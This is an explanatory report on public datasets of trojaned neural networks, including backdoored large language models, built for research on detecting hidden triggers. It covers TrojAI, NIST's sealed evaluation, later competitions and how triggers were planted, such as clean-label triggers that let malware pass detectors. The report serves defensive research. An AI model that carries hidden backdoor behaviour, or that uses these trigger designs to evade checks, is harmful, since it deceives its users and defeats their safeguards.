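# Public Collections of Trojaned Neural Networks for Backdoor Detection Research

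## What is a trojaned neural network, and why publish thousands of them?

A trojaned neural network is a machine-learning model in which someone has planted hidden behaviour. The model works normally on ordinary inputs and misbehaves only when an input contains a feature the attacker chose. Many researchers call this a backdoor. Since 2020, government bodies and academic competitions have released thousands of these networks, mixed with ordinary ones, so that anyone can try to write software that tells the two apart. The largest collection comes from TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence community's research agency, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA). TrojAI's test teams trained some 19,000 models.

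A neural network computes its output through a long series of arithmetic operations that use numbers called weights, often millions of them. Training adjusts the weights until the network gives the right answers on a set of labelled examples. No programmer writes the resulting rules, and usually no one can work them out by reading the weights, so a network can contain an extra rule that its owner doesn't know about.

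### The stop sign with a yellow square

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) give the standard example in *BadNets*. They started with 8,612 photographs of US traffic signs in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. They pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto some of the stop signs and changed the labels of those pictures to "speed limit". Then they trained a network to find and classify signs using both the altered and unaltered pictures. It learned to recognize the signs, but also to classify a stop sign with a yellow square as a speed limit sign.

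The yellow square is the *trigger*, the input feature that activates the hidden behaviour. The answer "speed limit" is the *target behaviour*. *The TrojAI Software Framework* (Karra, Ashcraft and Fendley, 2020) defines the *trojan* as the alternate behaviour that the model shows when the trigger is present. A *clean model* is trained for the same task without a trojan. The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the model shows the target behaviour.

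| Percentage of signs | Clean model | Trojaned model |
|---|---|---|
| Stop signs classified correctly | 89.7 | 87.8 |
| Speed limit signs classified correctly | 88.3 | 82.9 |
| Warning signs classified correctly | 91.0 | 93.3 |
| Average accuracy on ordinary signs | 90.0 | 89.3 |
| Stop signs with a yellow square classified as speed limit signs (ASR) | not reported | 90.3 |

Average accuracy hardly changes. Accuracy on speed limit signs falls by more than five points, to 82.9%, but a customer without a clean version of the network for comparison would have no reason to find that odd. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled the stop sign a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. This was a single photograph, but it showed that the trigger could work on a real sign as well as in edited images.

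A high ASR alone does not make a good trojan, since a network that labeled every input "speed limit" would have an ASR of 100%. Karra and colleagues' software therefore also measures accuracy on ordinary inputs, both across all classes and for only the classes the attacker tampered with.

Target behaviours vary widely. Gu and colleagues trained one digit classifier to answer with the next digit up whenever the trigger appeared. The TrojAI software documentation shows a game-playing program that boxes competently until the trigger appears and then lets its opponent punch it. The trigger can also be an ordinary object. IARPA's public page for the programme, *TrojAI*, gives the example of a classifier that separates soldiers from civilians by their fatigues. An attacker might train it to label anyone with a certain military patch a civilian. The trigger has to be rare in normal use, or it will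 activate the trojan during testing and reveal it.

Trojans are easy to confuse with two related problems, data poisoning and adversarial examples. Data poisoning in general means corrupting training data so that a model works badly overall, whereas a trojan leaves ordinary performance alone. Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, to exploit errors already present in a normally trained model. *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, distinguishes a trigger, which works on arbitrary images, from an adversarial change, which works only on the image it was made for. However, some adversarial patterns also work across many images, so a program that looks for suspicious patches may find a weak spot in a clean model and report a trojan.

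### From hidden payloads to poisoned training

An early version of the idea looked more like conventional malware. Geigel (2013) hid a malicious program inside a network's weights and modified the code around the network, so that one specific input made the computer treat the stored data as instructions. The attacker had to tamper with the software as well as the training data.

BadNets needed no software tampering. Gu and colleagues reasoned that an attacker would ideally add a second network to detect the trigger, but that the customer usually specifies the architecture and would notice. The attacker therefore has to fit the trigger detector into the weights of the network the customer ordered. This was easy on handwritten digits. Using one bright pixel in the corner as the trigger, they tried all 90 ways of making the network misread one digit as another. Error on ordinary images rose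 by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the attack failed on at most 0.09% of triggered images.

They then asked whether a trojan survives when a customer adapts a downloaded model to a new task, a common practice called transfer learning. They retrained the final layers of a trojaned US sign network on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The adapted network scored 74.9% on ordinary Swedish signs, slightly better than the 72.7% of a network adapted from an untrojaned original. With the trigger present, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, against 70.2% for the untrojaned one. The trojan survived in a weakened form that still caused errors but no longer steered the answer to a chosen label. By amplifying the neurons that respond to the trigger, the attackers could lower accuracy on signs with the trigger to 45.1%, but this also lowered accuracy on ordinary signs to 68.3%.

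Defences followed within two years. Neural Cleanse (Wang et al., 2019) is based on the observation that a trojan creates a shortcut to one label. Getting a network to label every picture in a collection "speed limit sign" normally takes large changes to the pictures, but with the trojaned network, adding a small yellow square is enough. For each possible label, the program therefore searches for the smallest change that makes the network give every input that label. It flags the network as possibly trojaned if one label needs a much smaller change than the rest.

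### The buyer's problem

BadNets considers a user who wants a network and a trainer who supplies it. The user tests the network on private examples and accepts it if its accuracy reaches an agreed level. A malicious trainer must reach that level while changing the network's answers on inputs that contain a trigger. Since the user's examples contain no triggers, passing the test is no evidence about whether the network has a trojan.

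TrojAI adopted this situation and made it stricter. The U.S. Army Research Office's *Broad Agency Announcement for TrojAI* (2019), the call for proposals that opened the programme, assumed that the user already has the finished model and only has to decide whether to deploy it. A detector would receive the architecture, the weights, the source code and perhaps a few ordinary inputs, and would return a probability that the model contains a trojan. It could not use the training data or training logs, compare the model with a copy known to be untampered, rely on human judgement, try every possible trigger, or depend on knowing the attacker's method.

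The Army Research Office argued that buyers can't simply insist on clean training data, because modern datasets can run to a billion items collected from the public, too many to clean or monitor, and many developers start from somebody else's published model. A supplier may also be malicious, compromised or careless, and someone could alter the model in storage or in transit. These are reasons to check the model as delivered, but earlier checks are still useful. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) recommend defences at every stage. They also say that hidden triggers have not yet turned up in the wild, so the case for the threat rests on laboratory demonstrations and on how easily models change hands.

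*Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) sorts defences by what they examine. Dataset-level detection looks for poisoned examples in the training set, such as stop signs with the wrong label. It requires access to the data and misses attacks that alter the weights directly. Input-level detection checks whether a given picture is setting off a trojan. It can protect a car on the road, but it needs the triggered picture, so the attack has already begun. Model-level detection checks whether the network contains a trojan before anyone has seen the trigger. A buyer has to solve this last problem, and the public collections exist mainly to study it.

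### One model is one data point

A program that correctly flags one trojaned sign classifier might have found the trojan, or it might flag every network, or every network with poor accuracy on speed limit signs. Only tests on more networks can distinguish these possibilities. Some of those networks must be clean, because a detector that flags everything makes no mistakes on a set of only trojaned networks.

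Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Trojan Detection Challenge* that the input to a trojan detector is an entire neural network. Each data point therefore requires a full training run, so a dataset of thousands, which would be small for an ordinary image task, is a large undertaking. Xu and colleagues' detector is a small network that learns to classify other networks from their outputs on ten specially tuned queries. To train it, they built 2,048 clean models and 2,048 trojaned ones with varied triggers and target labels, and they built further models to test it. The detector worked tolerably with 128 models of each kind, and its accuracy kept growing as they added more.

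Small or idiosyncratic test sets had already caused problems. Karra and colleagues complained that published attack results were hard to replicate because every group poisoned its data and trained its models differently. They also said that nobody knew whether a detector that worked on one kind of trigger would work on another. They generated a large set of trojaned digit classifiers and ran Neural Cleanse on them, a detector whose inventors had reported high effectiveness on several tasks, including digit classification. It found anomalies in about 18% of the new models.

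Laboratories could each train their own trojaned networks, but sharing them makes results comparable and spares smaller groups the cost of computing. Mazeika and colleagues barred entrants in the competition's detection and analysis tasks from training extra trojaned networks, so that wealthy teams could not buy an advantage. The Army Research Office planned for TrojAI to publish labelled models for building detectors and to keep others back for scoring. Reese and colleagues describe the open datasets and public leaderboard as an attempt to draw in researchers from outside the programme.

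The labels have to be right. After the first round, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which ran the tests, told participants that a software bug had left four models marked "poisoned" with no trigger embedded in them. Two of these were in the test set of 100, so a perfect detector would have lost marks for correctly calling them clean. The models also have to be well trained. Reese and colleagues found that a badly trained network that keeps misclassifying one category can look much like a trojaned one, so the test team tried to make every model as accurate as possible.

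### Scoring a detector by hand

Most detectors give each model a score, and a higher score means the model is more suspicious. Researchers usually summarize these scores with the area under the ROC curve (AUC, also written AUROC or ROC-AUC). The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen trojaned model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.0.

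Three trojaned models might have scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three clean ones might have scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are nine ways to pair a trojaned model with a clean one.

| Trojaned model's score | Higher than clean 0.6? | Higher than clean 0.3? | Higher than clean 0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.7 | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.4 | no | yes | yes |

The trojaned model wins eight of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. (A tie would count as half a win.)

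AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If all six are divided by ten, the AUC stays at 0.89, although the detector now gives the model it scores highest only a 9% chance of containing a trojan. TrojAI's original measure, cross-entropy, penalises this. It averages −ln(*p*) over the trojaned models and −ln(1 − *p*) over the clean ones, where *p* is the reported probability, and lower is better. Answering 0.5 every time gives 0.693. The six original scores give 0.46, and the divided scores give 1.40, far worse than guessing. Reese and colleagues report that teams spent much of their effort adjusting probabilities to suit this measure, and that the programme eventually made AUC its main one.

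TrojAI (2020) reported at the end of its first round that the leading team's detector had reached an AUC of 0.9708 on a further 100 withheld models. If half of those models had trojans, they formed 2,500 pairs of one trojaned and one clean model, and the detector gave the trojaned model the higher score in 2,427 of them.

AUC also lets researchers compare one detector's performance across populations. Xu and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.92 for Neural Cleanse on digit classifiers with small patch triggers. On classifiers of small colour photographs with the same kind of trigger, its AUC was 0.54, barely better than chance. Their own detector scored 0.998 and 0.92 on the same two populations.

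A buyer still needs a cut-off score above which to reject a model, which AUC does not provide. How well a cut-off works depends on how common trojans are. If 20 of 1,000 models are trojaned, a proportion the Army Research Office proposed for some later stages, a detector that catches 18 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the clean models will raise 67 alarms, 49 of them false.

Most work on these collections uses either weight analysis or trigger inversion to detect trojans. Weight analysis looks for statistical traces of a trojan in the model's parameters, without running the model. Trigger inversion, which Neural Cleanse introduced, searches for a change to the input that causes a suspicious shift in the model's behaviour.

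## What do the public collections contain, and what was held back?

IARPA presented TrojAI to prospective bidders in February 2019, called for proposals that May and began the programme in 2020. At first, IARPA sought only detectors. In 2022 it added a second phase, which covered more kinds of model and added work on mitigation, which tries to suppress a trojan while keeping the model's ordinary performance. The last set of test models dates from December 2024, and the final report by Reese and colleagues is dated 23 January 2026.

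IARPA lists four prime contractors that developed the detectors: ARM, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International. They worked with researchers from Purdue, Indiana University Bloomington, UC San Diego, Boston University and other universities. NIST, the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and Sandia National Laboratories trained the models and ran the tests. This separation kept the answers from the people building detectors. *Trojan Detection Evaluation*, by Majurski, Juba and colleagues, describes TrojAI's early form as a collaboration between NIST, IARPA and the Applied Physics Laboratory. The laboratory's staff wrote much of the software for making trojaned models and co-authored the first datasets.

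In each round, the test team chose a task, such as classifying traffic signs, and trained clean and trojaned models to do it. The team published some of the models and kept the rest for scoring. Teams with no TrojAI contract could also enter. There were 27 rounds according to the final report, and NIST's *TrojAI Test and Evaluation Documentation* also lists an earlier round 0.

### Nineteen thousand models, 194 of them large language models

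The TrojAI rounds contain 19,264 models with 3,258.6 gigabytes (GB) of weights, and roughly half of the models have trojans. The table adds up the final report's figures by domain. The last column counts "leftover" models, which the test team trained but did not use in a round.

| Domain | Rounds | Models | Size (GB) | Training | Test | Holdout | Leftovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text processing (smaller language models) | 6 | 6,882 | 1,087.5 | 2,346 | 2,388 | 2,148 | 17,960 |
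| Image classification | 6 | 6,790 | 1,042.3 | 4,694 | 1,060 | 1,036 | 2,702 |
| Cybersecurity | 6 | 2,568 | 44.5 | 852 | 858 | 858 | 5,469 |
| Reinforcement learning | 4 | 1,912 | 61.2 | 588 | 662 | 662 | 985 |
| Object detection | 2 | 918 | 207.6 | 265 | 329 | 324 | 1,119 |
| Large language models | 3 | 194 | 815.4 | 25 | 169 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 27 | 19,264 | 3,258.6 | 8,770 | 5,466 | 5,028 | 28,235 |

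The first image models closely resemble the stop-sign classifier in BadNets. NIST's *image-classification-jun2020* describes networks that sort invented traffic signs, superimposed on photographs of roads, into five classes. All classify more than 99% of ordinary images correctly. The object detectors also locate objects within an image. Some were trained on everyday photographs, and others on street scenes with artificial objects added.

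The smaller language models each do one task, such as judging whether a review is positive, picking out names, or finding the answer to a question in a passage. The reinforcement-learning models are agents trained by trial and error on tasks such as crossing a simulated room without stepping in lava.

The cybersecurity rounds cover the most varied tasks. Some models detect malware in PDF files or Android apps. The Android models were trained on a collection of 5,560 malicious and 123,453 harmless apps gathered between 2010 and 2012. Others detect traffic between a hijacked computer and its controller by arranging the first 784 bytes of a network session in a 28-by-28 square and classifying it as a grayscale image. According to NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*, models in another round predict whether a piece of code will remain in its project for at least a month, as a rough measure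 of its quality.

These models vary widely in size. The PDF classifiers average about 0.17 MB, while the models in the first large-language-model round average 12.7 GB. The three large-language-model rounds account for 1% of the models but a quarter of the storage.

The number is small partly because work on large language models started late. Reese and colleagues say it became possible only after Meta released its LLaMA models in February 2023, and the first round with large language models came in April 2024. Cost was another limit. The test team trained models from scratch where it could, but it could only afford to fine-tune existing large language models, which means continuing to train a finished model on new examples.

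The final report calls large language models a security crisis and says they make traditional detection methods obsolete. TrojAI's own tests of these models are weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. The April 2024 round scored detectors on 12 models, six of them trojaned. That gives 36 pairs of a trojaned and a clean model, so reversing the ranking of one pair changes the AUC by 0.028, compared with 0.0004 for the 2,500 pairs in the first image round.

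A few of the counts conflict. The final report lists 12 training models for the April 2024 round, but NIST's *llm-pretrain-apr2024* lists only two, both trojaned, and refers users to Hugging Face, a public model library, for clean examples. For the February 2023 object-detection round, the final report lists 185 test models and NIST's catalogue entry lists 128. The differences add up to 67 models, which hardly affects the total, but anyone using those two rounds would need to count the folders to get an exact number.

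### The leftovers

The 28,235 leftover models outnumber the official ones. More than half of the leftovers, 15,464, come from a single round on sentiment classification in March 2021. Some were surplus because the team produced trojaned models in bulk. Others failed the release criteria because they were not accurate enough on ordinary inputs or their trigger did not work often enough.

NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2025) made the models public on 30 May 2025, with a warning that they "should not be considered high quality" and might be unfit for their stated purpose. Users have to check each model's metadata to see whether the model is worth keeping.

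Because of the release criteria, the official rounds consist largely of accurate models whose triggers work reliably. A real attacker might do a worse job, and a real supplier might deliver a mediocre clean model. A detector's score on the official rounds doesn't show how well it would work in either case, but it can be tested on the thousands of rejected models, which include no large language models.

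### How the sealed test worked

NIST split the models in a typical round into three partitions. It published the training partition, with labels, so that teams could build and tune their detectors. It kept the test partition on its own machines and used it for the official scores. It also kept a holdout partition to check whether detectors that did well on the test models did equally well on new ones.

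During a round, NIST kept the withheld models private and ran the teams' detectors on them. Each team packaged its detector as a Singularity container, a single file that holds a program and the software it needs, and shared it with a NIST account through Google Drive. A script at NIST checked for new files about every ten minutes, copied each one to a virtual machine (a simulated computer isolated from the machine it runs on) and started it there. All network connections were switched off so the detector could not get outside help or send the models out.

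The detector received one model at a time and had to return a single probability for it. NIST's *Submission* rules treat a missing answer as 0.5, so a detector that ran out of time lost points just as a guess would have. NIST's *System Architecture* gives a limit of 36 hours for a full run. Some later rounds set the limit per model, with 30 minutes in the April 2024 language-model round and an hour in the language-model mitigation round. These limits most constrain methods that search for triggers, which need far more computing than methods that only examine weights.

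When a run finished, NIST posted the scores on a public leaderboard and sent the team its logs. Teams could first check that their container ran by submitting it to a separate queue with a handful of public models. Because NIST was running outside teams' code on government computers, it required every team to name a contact person at an institution.

Reese and colleagues rejected the simpler option of sending out the unlabelled test models and asking for answers, because people could then have studied individual models by hand, which TrojAI ruled out. The sealed test was harder for researchers, because experimental code often breaks when its author isn't there to restart it, and fixing a container meant another upload and another wait.

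Teams could still get some information about the sealed models, because they could submit about every 12 hours and each submission returned a score. By keeping only the changes that raised the score, a team could gradually fit its detector to models it had never seen. The holdout partition was meant to expose this.

At the end of the first round, NIST ran the holdout test on every container that had met the success criterion, a cross-entropy below 0.3465. IceTorch and Perspecta met the criterion again, while trojaicy and Cassandra-XF missed it with scores of 0.399 and 0.414. TrojAI told participants that they had not collectively overfitted the test models. That is a fair reading, but the evidence for or against overfitting is weak. With only 100 holdout models, the margins of error on the two failing scores were about 0.13, so either team could have missed by chance.

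NIST later kept all rounds open to submissions indefinitely and ran the holdout models only when it saw a reason to. Five rounds, including all three on large language models, had no holdout partition and no comparable safeguard against fitting to the leaderboard.

TrojAI also deliberately shrank the training partitions. The first round had 1,000 training models and 100 test models. The sentiment round of April 2021 had 48 and 480, and the last language-model detection round had 11 and 136. TrojAI wanted detectors that could adapt to a new kind of model from one or two examples, as a buyer would probably have to. Such small training sets are of little use to detectors that learn from examples what trojaned weights look like.

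NIST's *Results* page cautions that a cross-entropy score describes performance on one dataset and does not measure a detector's general quality.

### Why NIST moved from cross-entropy to AUC

Cross-entropy heavily penalizes confident mistakes. If a clean model gets a trojan probability of 0.9, the penalty is −ln(1 − 0.9), or 2.30. If it gets 0.99, the penalty doubles to 4.61, even though anyone who rejects models above 0.5 would wrongly reject this one in both cases. At exactly 1.0 the penalty is infinite, so one such error would make the whole submission's score infinite.

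Three hypothetical detectors each classify 50 trojaned and 50 clean models. They make identical decisions, missing five trojaned models and flagging five clean ones, but assign different probabilities. The first gives every model it flags a 0.9 probability of being trojaned and every other model 0.1. The second uses 0.99 and 0.01, and the third uses 0.999 and 0.001.

| Probability given to suspected models | Penalty for a right answer | Penalty for a wrong answer | Cross-entropy | AUC |
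|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 2.30 | 0.325 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 4.61 | 0.470 | 0.90 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.692 | 0.90 |

The criterion for the first round was half of 0.693, the score for pure guessing. The first detector would have met it, and the second would have failed. The third classifies 90 of 100 models correctly but scores almost the same as guessing.

The third detector's cross-entropy penalty is justified. Its probabilities imply one error in a thousand cases, but it errs once in ten, so a buyer who took them literally would be badly misled. But TrojAI's main question was whether software could tell the two kinds of model apart at all. According to Reese and colleagues, the early detectors were often right but poorly calibrated, meaning that their confidence did not match their accuracy. Teams soon learned to clip their probabilities, for instance by capping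 them, which improved their scores without detecting any more trojans.

NIST had published the AUC from the beginning, along with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth. A single wrong answer can add at most 1 to the Brier score before averaging, so it penalizes overconfidence much less. AUC doesn't require calibrated probabilities, so NIST came to prefer it. The mitigation rounds needed a different measure because a repaired model has to be free of its trojan and still perform its original task.

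### When the withheld models came out

NIST released the first round in full almost as soon as it closed. On 3 August 2020, TrojAI announced that it would release the test and holdout models, and offered early access by email. NIST's catalogue entry for the holdout models has an issue date of 4 August. NIST continued to offer early access by request. When the object-detection round opened in February 2023, Majurski (2023) told participants in *object-detection-feb2023 is Live on the leaderboard* to ask for the training data while it went through the agency's publication process.

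Outsiders could not get the held-back models from many later rounds until the programme was over. On 26 August 2025, NIST published the 12 test models from the first large-language-model round and the 21 from the language-model mitigation round. The holdout models for code survival followed on 28 August. On 4 September, NIST released three more holdout partitions: 120 Android malware classifiers, 238 lava-avoiding agents, and 462 models that identify how a piece of malware was packed. The test models from the February 2023 object-detection round appeared on 11 September.

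The catalogue also has public entries from NIST for the test models of the last language-model detection round and the holdout models of the first object-detection round. The US Commerce Department's data catalogue repeats these two entries and marked both as updated on 4 September 2026. It also has an entry for the leftovers, with the same NIST description as before, which it marked as updated on 20 August 2026.

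NIST keeps its catalogue entries on government sites, but the download links lead to Google Drive folders, which could move or close while the entries remain. Researchers who depend on a partition would benefit from keeping their own copy.

The documentation also has not been updated to match the releases. NIST's page for *mitigation-llm-instruct-oct2024* links to the test models near the top but lists them further down as not available for download. Many catalogue entries for test and holdout partitions begin "This is the training data", so someone who relies on the description instead of the title could easily train a detector on the models meant for testing it.

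Publication also made scores on these models harder to verify. Before a partition was released, NIST ran each team's detection program on models the team could not inspect. A team that downloads the partition today can look at every label before testing its program. Its result may be honest, but readers have to trust that the team did not use the labels to improve it.

### What comes with a model

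In the first round, every model has its own folder containing the trained network, a set of ordinary example images and a file with a single number that shows whether the model is trojaned. A spreadsheet for the whole dataset gives the details, including the colour of the trigger. NIST wanted to know what makes a trojan hard to detect, so it systematically varied the network's architecture, the size of the trigger and the share of training images that contained it. The spreadsheet records these choices, so anyone can compare them with a detector's errors. NIST did so and found no strong relation between any of the three and the detectors' cross-entropy.

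In the April 2024 language-model round, some folders include example text that shows the trigger and the model's response, so a user can activate the trojan. Each mitigation model comes with 100 test prompts, which a team's software could not access while repairing the model.

NIST's *License* states that works by the agency's employees have no copyright protection in the United States, and it grants everyone a free and irrevocable right to copy, modify and redistribute the data. Users must credit NIST and accept the data as is, without warranty. The data licence has no clause about harmful uses. NIST also reserved the right to use teams' submitted detectors in internal, unpublished experiments, for example when designing new rounds.

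### Collections from competitions and universities

The Trojan Detection Challenge (2022), a competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS with a $50,000 prize pool, focused more sharply than TrojAI on how hard it is to find hidden behaviour designed to escape detection. In one track, entrants tried to separate trojaned networks from clean ones. In another, they tried to identify a trojan's target label or reconstruct its trigger. In the third, they built trojaned networks meant to evade detectors. The triggers still had to work, with an average attack success rate of at least 97% for each set of networks. In a final round, entrants tried to detect new networks made with the winning attack.

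The organisers withheld less than NIST did. They gave entrants the test networks and kept back only the labels. The rules allowed teams to exploit patterns across the whole test set, for instance by clustering the networks and treating each cluster as one kind. A TrojAI container had to classify one model at a time and was meant for a buyer with only one model. Methods that rely on clustering would not help that buyer, so results from the two contests are not directly comparable.

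The organisers also had to keep entrants from winning by using differences between networks that had nothing to do with a trojan, such as the type of Python object that stores a network or a counter left over from training. The rules banned the use of such clues and asked entrants to report any they found. Entrants could use anything derived from the trained parameters.

The Trojan Detection Challenge files are on Zenodo, a public archive for research data. The main download is 32.3 GB and contains the training and validation networks for all tracks. The test networks are in a separate download for each track. The detection download is 23.7 GB and also includes that track's training and validation networks. The final-round networks take up 851.3 MB.

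Two later contests used language models. "Find the Trojan", held at the SaTML security conference in 2024, provided five Llama-2 models trained to refuse harmful requests unless a secret trigger was present. Entrants had to find the triggers. In the Anti-BAD Challenge of 2026, entrants know that every model has a trojan and try to neutralise it. The *Starter Kit* contains 18 trojaned models, three for each of six tasks in text generation, classification and multilingual work, based on popular designs such as Llama and Qwen. Entrants run the models on the test inputs and submit the output for scoring. In the final phase they may also submit code, which must reproduce their results within 24 hours on a single GPU.

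Both language-model sets are useful for testing defences and trigger searches, but they include no clean models, so researchers can't use them to measure a detector's false alarms. Universities have also released populations of models. Two from TrojAI's early days, Universal Litmus Patterns and Odyssey, consist of image classifiers. Reese and colleagues also mention BackdoorLLM, a benchmark with a standard procedure for researchers to make and evaluate their own trojaned language models.

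| Collection | Where the files are | Conditions of access | Labels and triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI rounds | Google Drive, through NIST's catalogue | No registration; credit to NIST | A label for each model; trigger details vary by round |
| TrojAI leftovers | Google Drive, through NIST's catalogue | As above, with a warning about quality | Metadata for each model |
| Trojan Detection Challenge 2022 | Zenodo | Open download; registration only to compete | Labels for training networks; validation labels since the contest ended |
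| Find the Trojan, 2024 | Hugging Face | Login, contact details and promises about use | All models trojaned; entrants had to find the triggers |
| Anti-BAD Challenge, 2026 | GitHub | Public; scoring through the website Codabench | All models trojaned; no answers for the test inputs |

"Find the Trojan" placed the most conditions on its users. To download *Dataset for the competition*, a visitor has to log in, share contact details and acknowledge that the model's output can be harmful. The visitor also promises not to run experiments that harm people and not to use the output beyond the competition. Read literally, the last promise would rule out much of the follow-up research that makes such a collection valuable. These conditions would not stop someone with bad intentions, but the organisers would have contact details for whoever downloaded the dataset.

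## How were the trojans put into the models?

Most of the trojans in the public collections came from poisoned training data, as in BadNets. The builders had to repeat the process thousands of times, with enough variety that a detector couldn't succeed by learning to recognise one kind of trigger.

TrojAI's early image rounds used an open-source Python package that Karra and colleagues wrote at the Applied Physics Laboratory. One module, datagen, builds examples by transforming and combining parts, such as by pasting a shape onto a sign and blurring the result. The other, modelgen, trains the models. A table with one row per example connects the two. Each row lists the file, the true label, the label to use in training, and whether the example contains a trigger. For a stop sign with a yellow square, the true label would be "stop" and the training label "speed limit". A researcher can train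 any number of models from one such table and later look up what data they were trained on.

### Invented signs and coloured polygons

For the first round, the test team drew its classes from 600 invented traffic signs. Artificial pictures let the team control everything in the scene. According to NIST, the software added rain and fog, changed the viewing angle, rotated images by up to 30 degrees and varied the sign's position, so that a model had to recognise the sign itself rather than incidental features of the picture.

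The trigger was a polygon with 3 to 12 sides, in one random colour, at some position on the sign. It covered roughly 6% or 20% of the sign's area. Roughly 10% or 50% of the training images in the target class contained it.

The second round was much more varied. NIST's *image-classification-aug2020* lists more than 20 network architectures, 5 to 25 classes of sign, and poisoning rates from 1% to 50%. Some of the triggers were Instagram-style filters that change the colours of the whole picture, for example by giving it a sepia tone. Each trojan attacked one class, two classes or all of them.

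In TrojAI's *Round 3 is Now Live!* (2020), the organisers told participants that they were moving straight to a third round, partly because of concerns about false positives in the second. Adversarial weak spots in clean models can look like trojans, so the third round kept the earlier design but added adversarial training, in which the software alters some training images to fool the network and then trains it to classify them correctly. NIST's *image-classification-dec2020* reports that this was applied to 10% or 30% of the training batches, with each pixel value shifted by at most 4, 8 or 16 steps out of 255. Reese and colleagues explain that adversarial training widens the gap between planted triggers and accidental weaknesses, but false positives remained a problem throughout the programme.

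### Triggers with conditions attached

The simplest kind of trigger makes the model give the target label to any sign with the patch. A detector such as Neural Cleanse is well suited to finding it, because it looks for one small change that pushes every picture towards the same label. TrojAI also built triggers that work only under certain conditions.

| Type of trigger | When it activates the trojan |
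|---|---|
| Global | On an object of any class |
| Class-conditional | Only on objects of a chosen source class |
| Location-conditional ("spatial") | Only in a certain place, such as the bottom left of the sign |
| Colour-conditional ("spectral") | Only in a certain colour, such as red |
| Whole-image filter | When the colours of the entire picture change in a certain way |

A network doesn't automatically learn such conditions. Suppose the builder wants a red polygon to turn class 2 into class 3. If the polygon appears only on class 2 signs in training, the network may learn the simpler rule that a red polygon means class 3. The test team also put the polygon on signs of other classes and kept their correct labels. These decoys trained the network to respond to the polygon only on class 2 signs. The team also used incorrect triggers that had no effect.

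Some models contain several trojans, up to four. One trigger might make the model label class 2 as class 3, while another makes it label class 5 as class 1. Two triggers can also share a source class, so that the model labels a class 2 sign as class 3 when it carries a red polygon and as class 4 when it carries a blue one. Reese and colleagues say four was a practical limit, since each extra trigger raises the risk of ordinary misclassification.

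The conditions make the collection a better test of trigger inversion because each one violates an assumption that makes the search easier. A class-conditional trigger has no effect on most of the pictures a detector might try it on, and a filter trigger has no compact patch for the detector to find.

### Object detectors that lose a zebra

An object detector draws a labelled box around each thing it finds, which gives an attacker more to interfere with. TrojAI's triggers could delete a box, add a false one, move one or change its label. In one of the final report's examples, the model finds every zebra in a photograph except the one with a patch on it.

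A trigger's effect could be local or global. A local trigger sits on an object and affects only that object, while a global trigger can sit in the background and affect every object of a class. For example, a patch on a wall could hide all the pedestrians in a street. The team also gave the polygons textures, which made them harder to reconstruct.

For the February 2023 round, NIST used artificial scenes built from Cityscapes street photographs and real aerial photographs from DOTA_v2. In one of the aerial photographs, the trigger lies in the middle of a roundabout, where a viewer might mistake it for public art.

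### Malware with the right label

In most of the cybersecurity rounds, the test team put the trigger into some of the harmless training files without changing any labels. The model learned to treat the trigger as evidence that a file is safe, and it applies this to malicious files too, so an attacker can use the trigger to get malware past the detector. Researchers call this a clean-label attack, and checking the training data for wrong labels would not reveal it.

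The PDF models take as input 135 numbers that describe each document, such as its page count and how many pieces of JavaScript it contains. The training set had 9,000 harmless files and 10,982 malicious ones. To design a trigger, the team worked out which of the 135 numbers most influenced a clean model, then set between 3 and 30 of them to chosen values.

Such a trigger is useful to an attacker only if a real file can have those values, so the team discarded any combination that could not be turned back into a valid PDF. In the Android round, it changed only the permissions and hardware components listed in an app's manifest, which an attacker could easily edit. In the network-traffic rounds, it changed only the payload (the content a packet carries) so that the addressing information stayed valid.

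The second network-traffic round repeated the first, except that the team randomised the network addresses in the data. Without this correction, the models could learn to recognise particular machines instead of malicious traffic.

In the August 2024 round, the models identify the packer (a tool that compresses or disguises a program) used on a piece of malware. The trigger is an extra section of arbitrary bytes in the file. It makes the model more likely to answer "upx", the name of a common packer.

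### Agents that walk into lava

A reinforcement-learning agent learns by acting in a simulated world and adjusting its weights to earn more reward, so it has no labelled examples to poison. Earlier researchers had put trojans into Atari-playing agents by adding a grey square to the corner of the screen, which is similar to what TrojAI was already doing with images. The team wanted something different and built most of its agents in MiniGrid, a simple world of coloured squares.

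In the first of these rounds, LavaWorld, the agent starts in the top left corner of a grid and has to reach a green square in the bottom right. A line of lava crosses the grid, with one safe gap. The agent sees only the 7-by-7 block of squares in front of it. Reaching the green square at step *t*, out of a maximum of *T*, earns a reward of

1 − 0.9 × *t*/*T*.

With a limit of 100 steps, an agent that arrives at step 20 earns 0.82, and one that arrives at step 80 earns 0.28. Entering the lava ends the attempt and earns nothing.

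To plant the trojan, the team reversed the rewards whenever the trigger was present. Entering the lava then earned the time-discounted reward, and reaching the green square earned nothing. The team mixed ordinary and triggered attempts during training, and the agent learned both behaviours. The right mixture depended on the trigger, the task and the training method. (The formula printed in the final report doesn't match its explanation of the reversal. In the example above, the formula would pay 0.18 for reaching the green square at step 20 and still nothing for the lava. Anyone rebuilding the environment should follow the explanation.)

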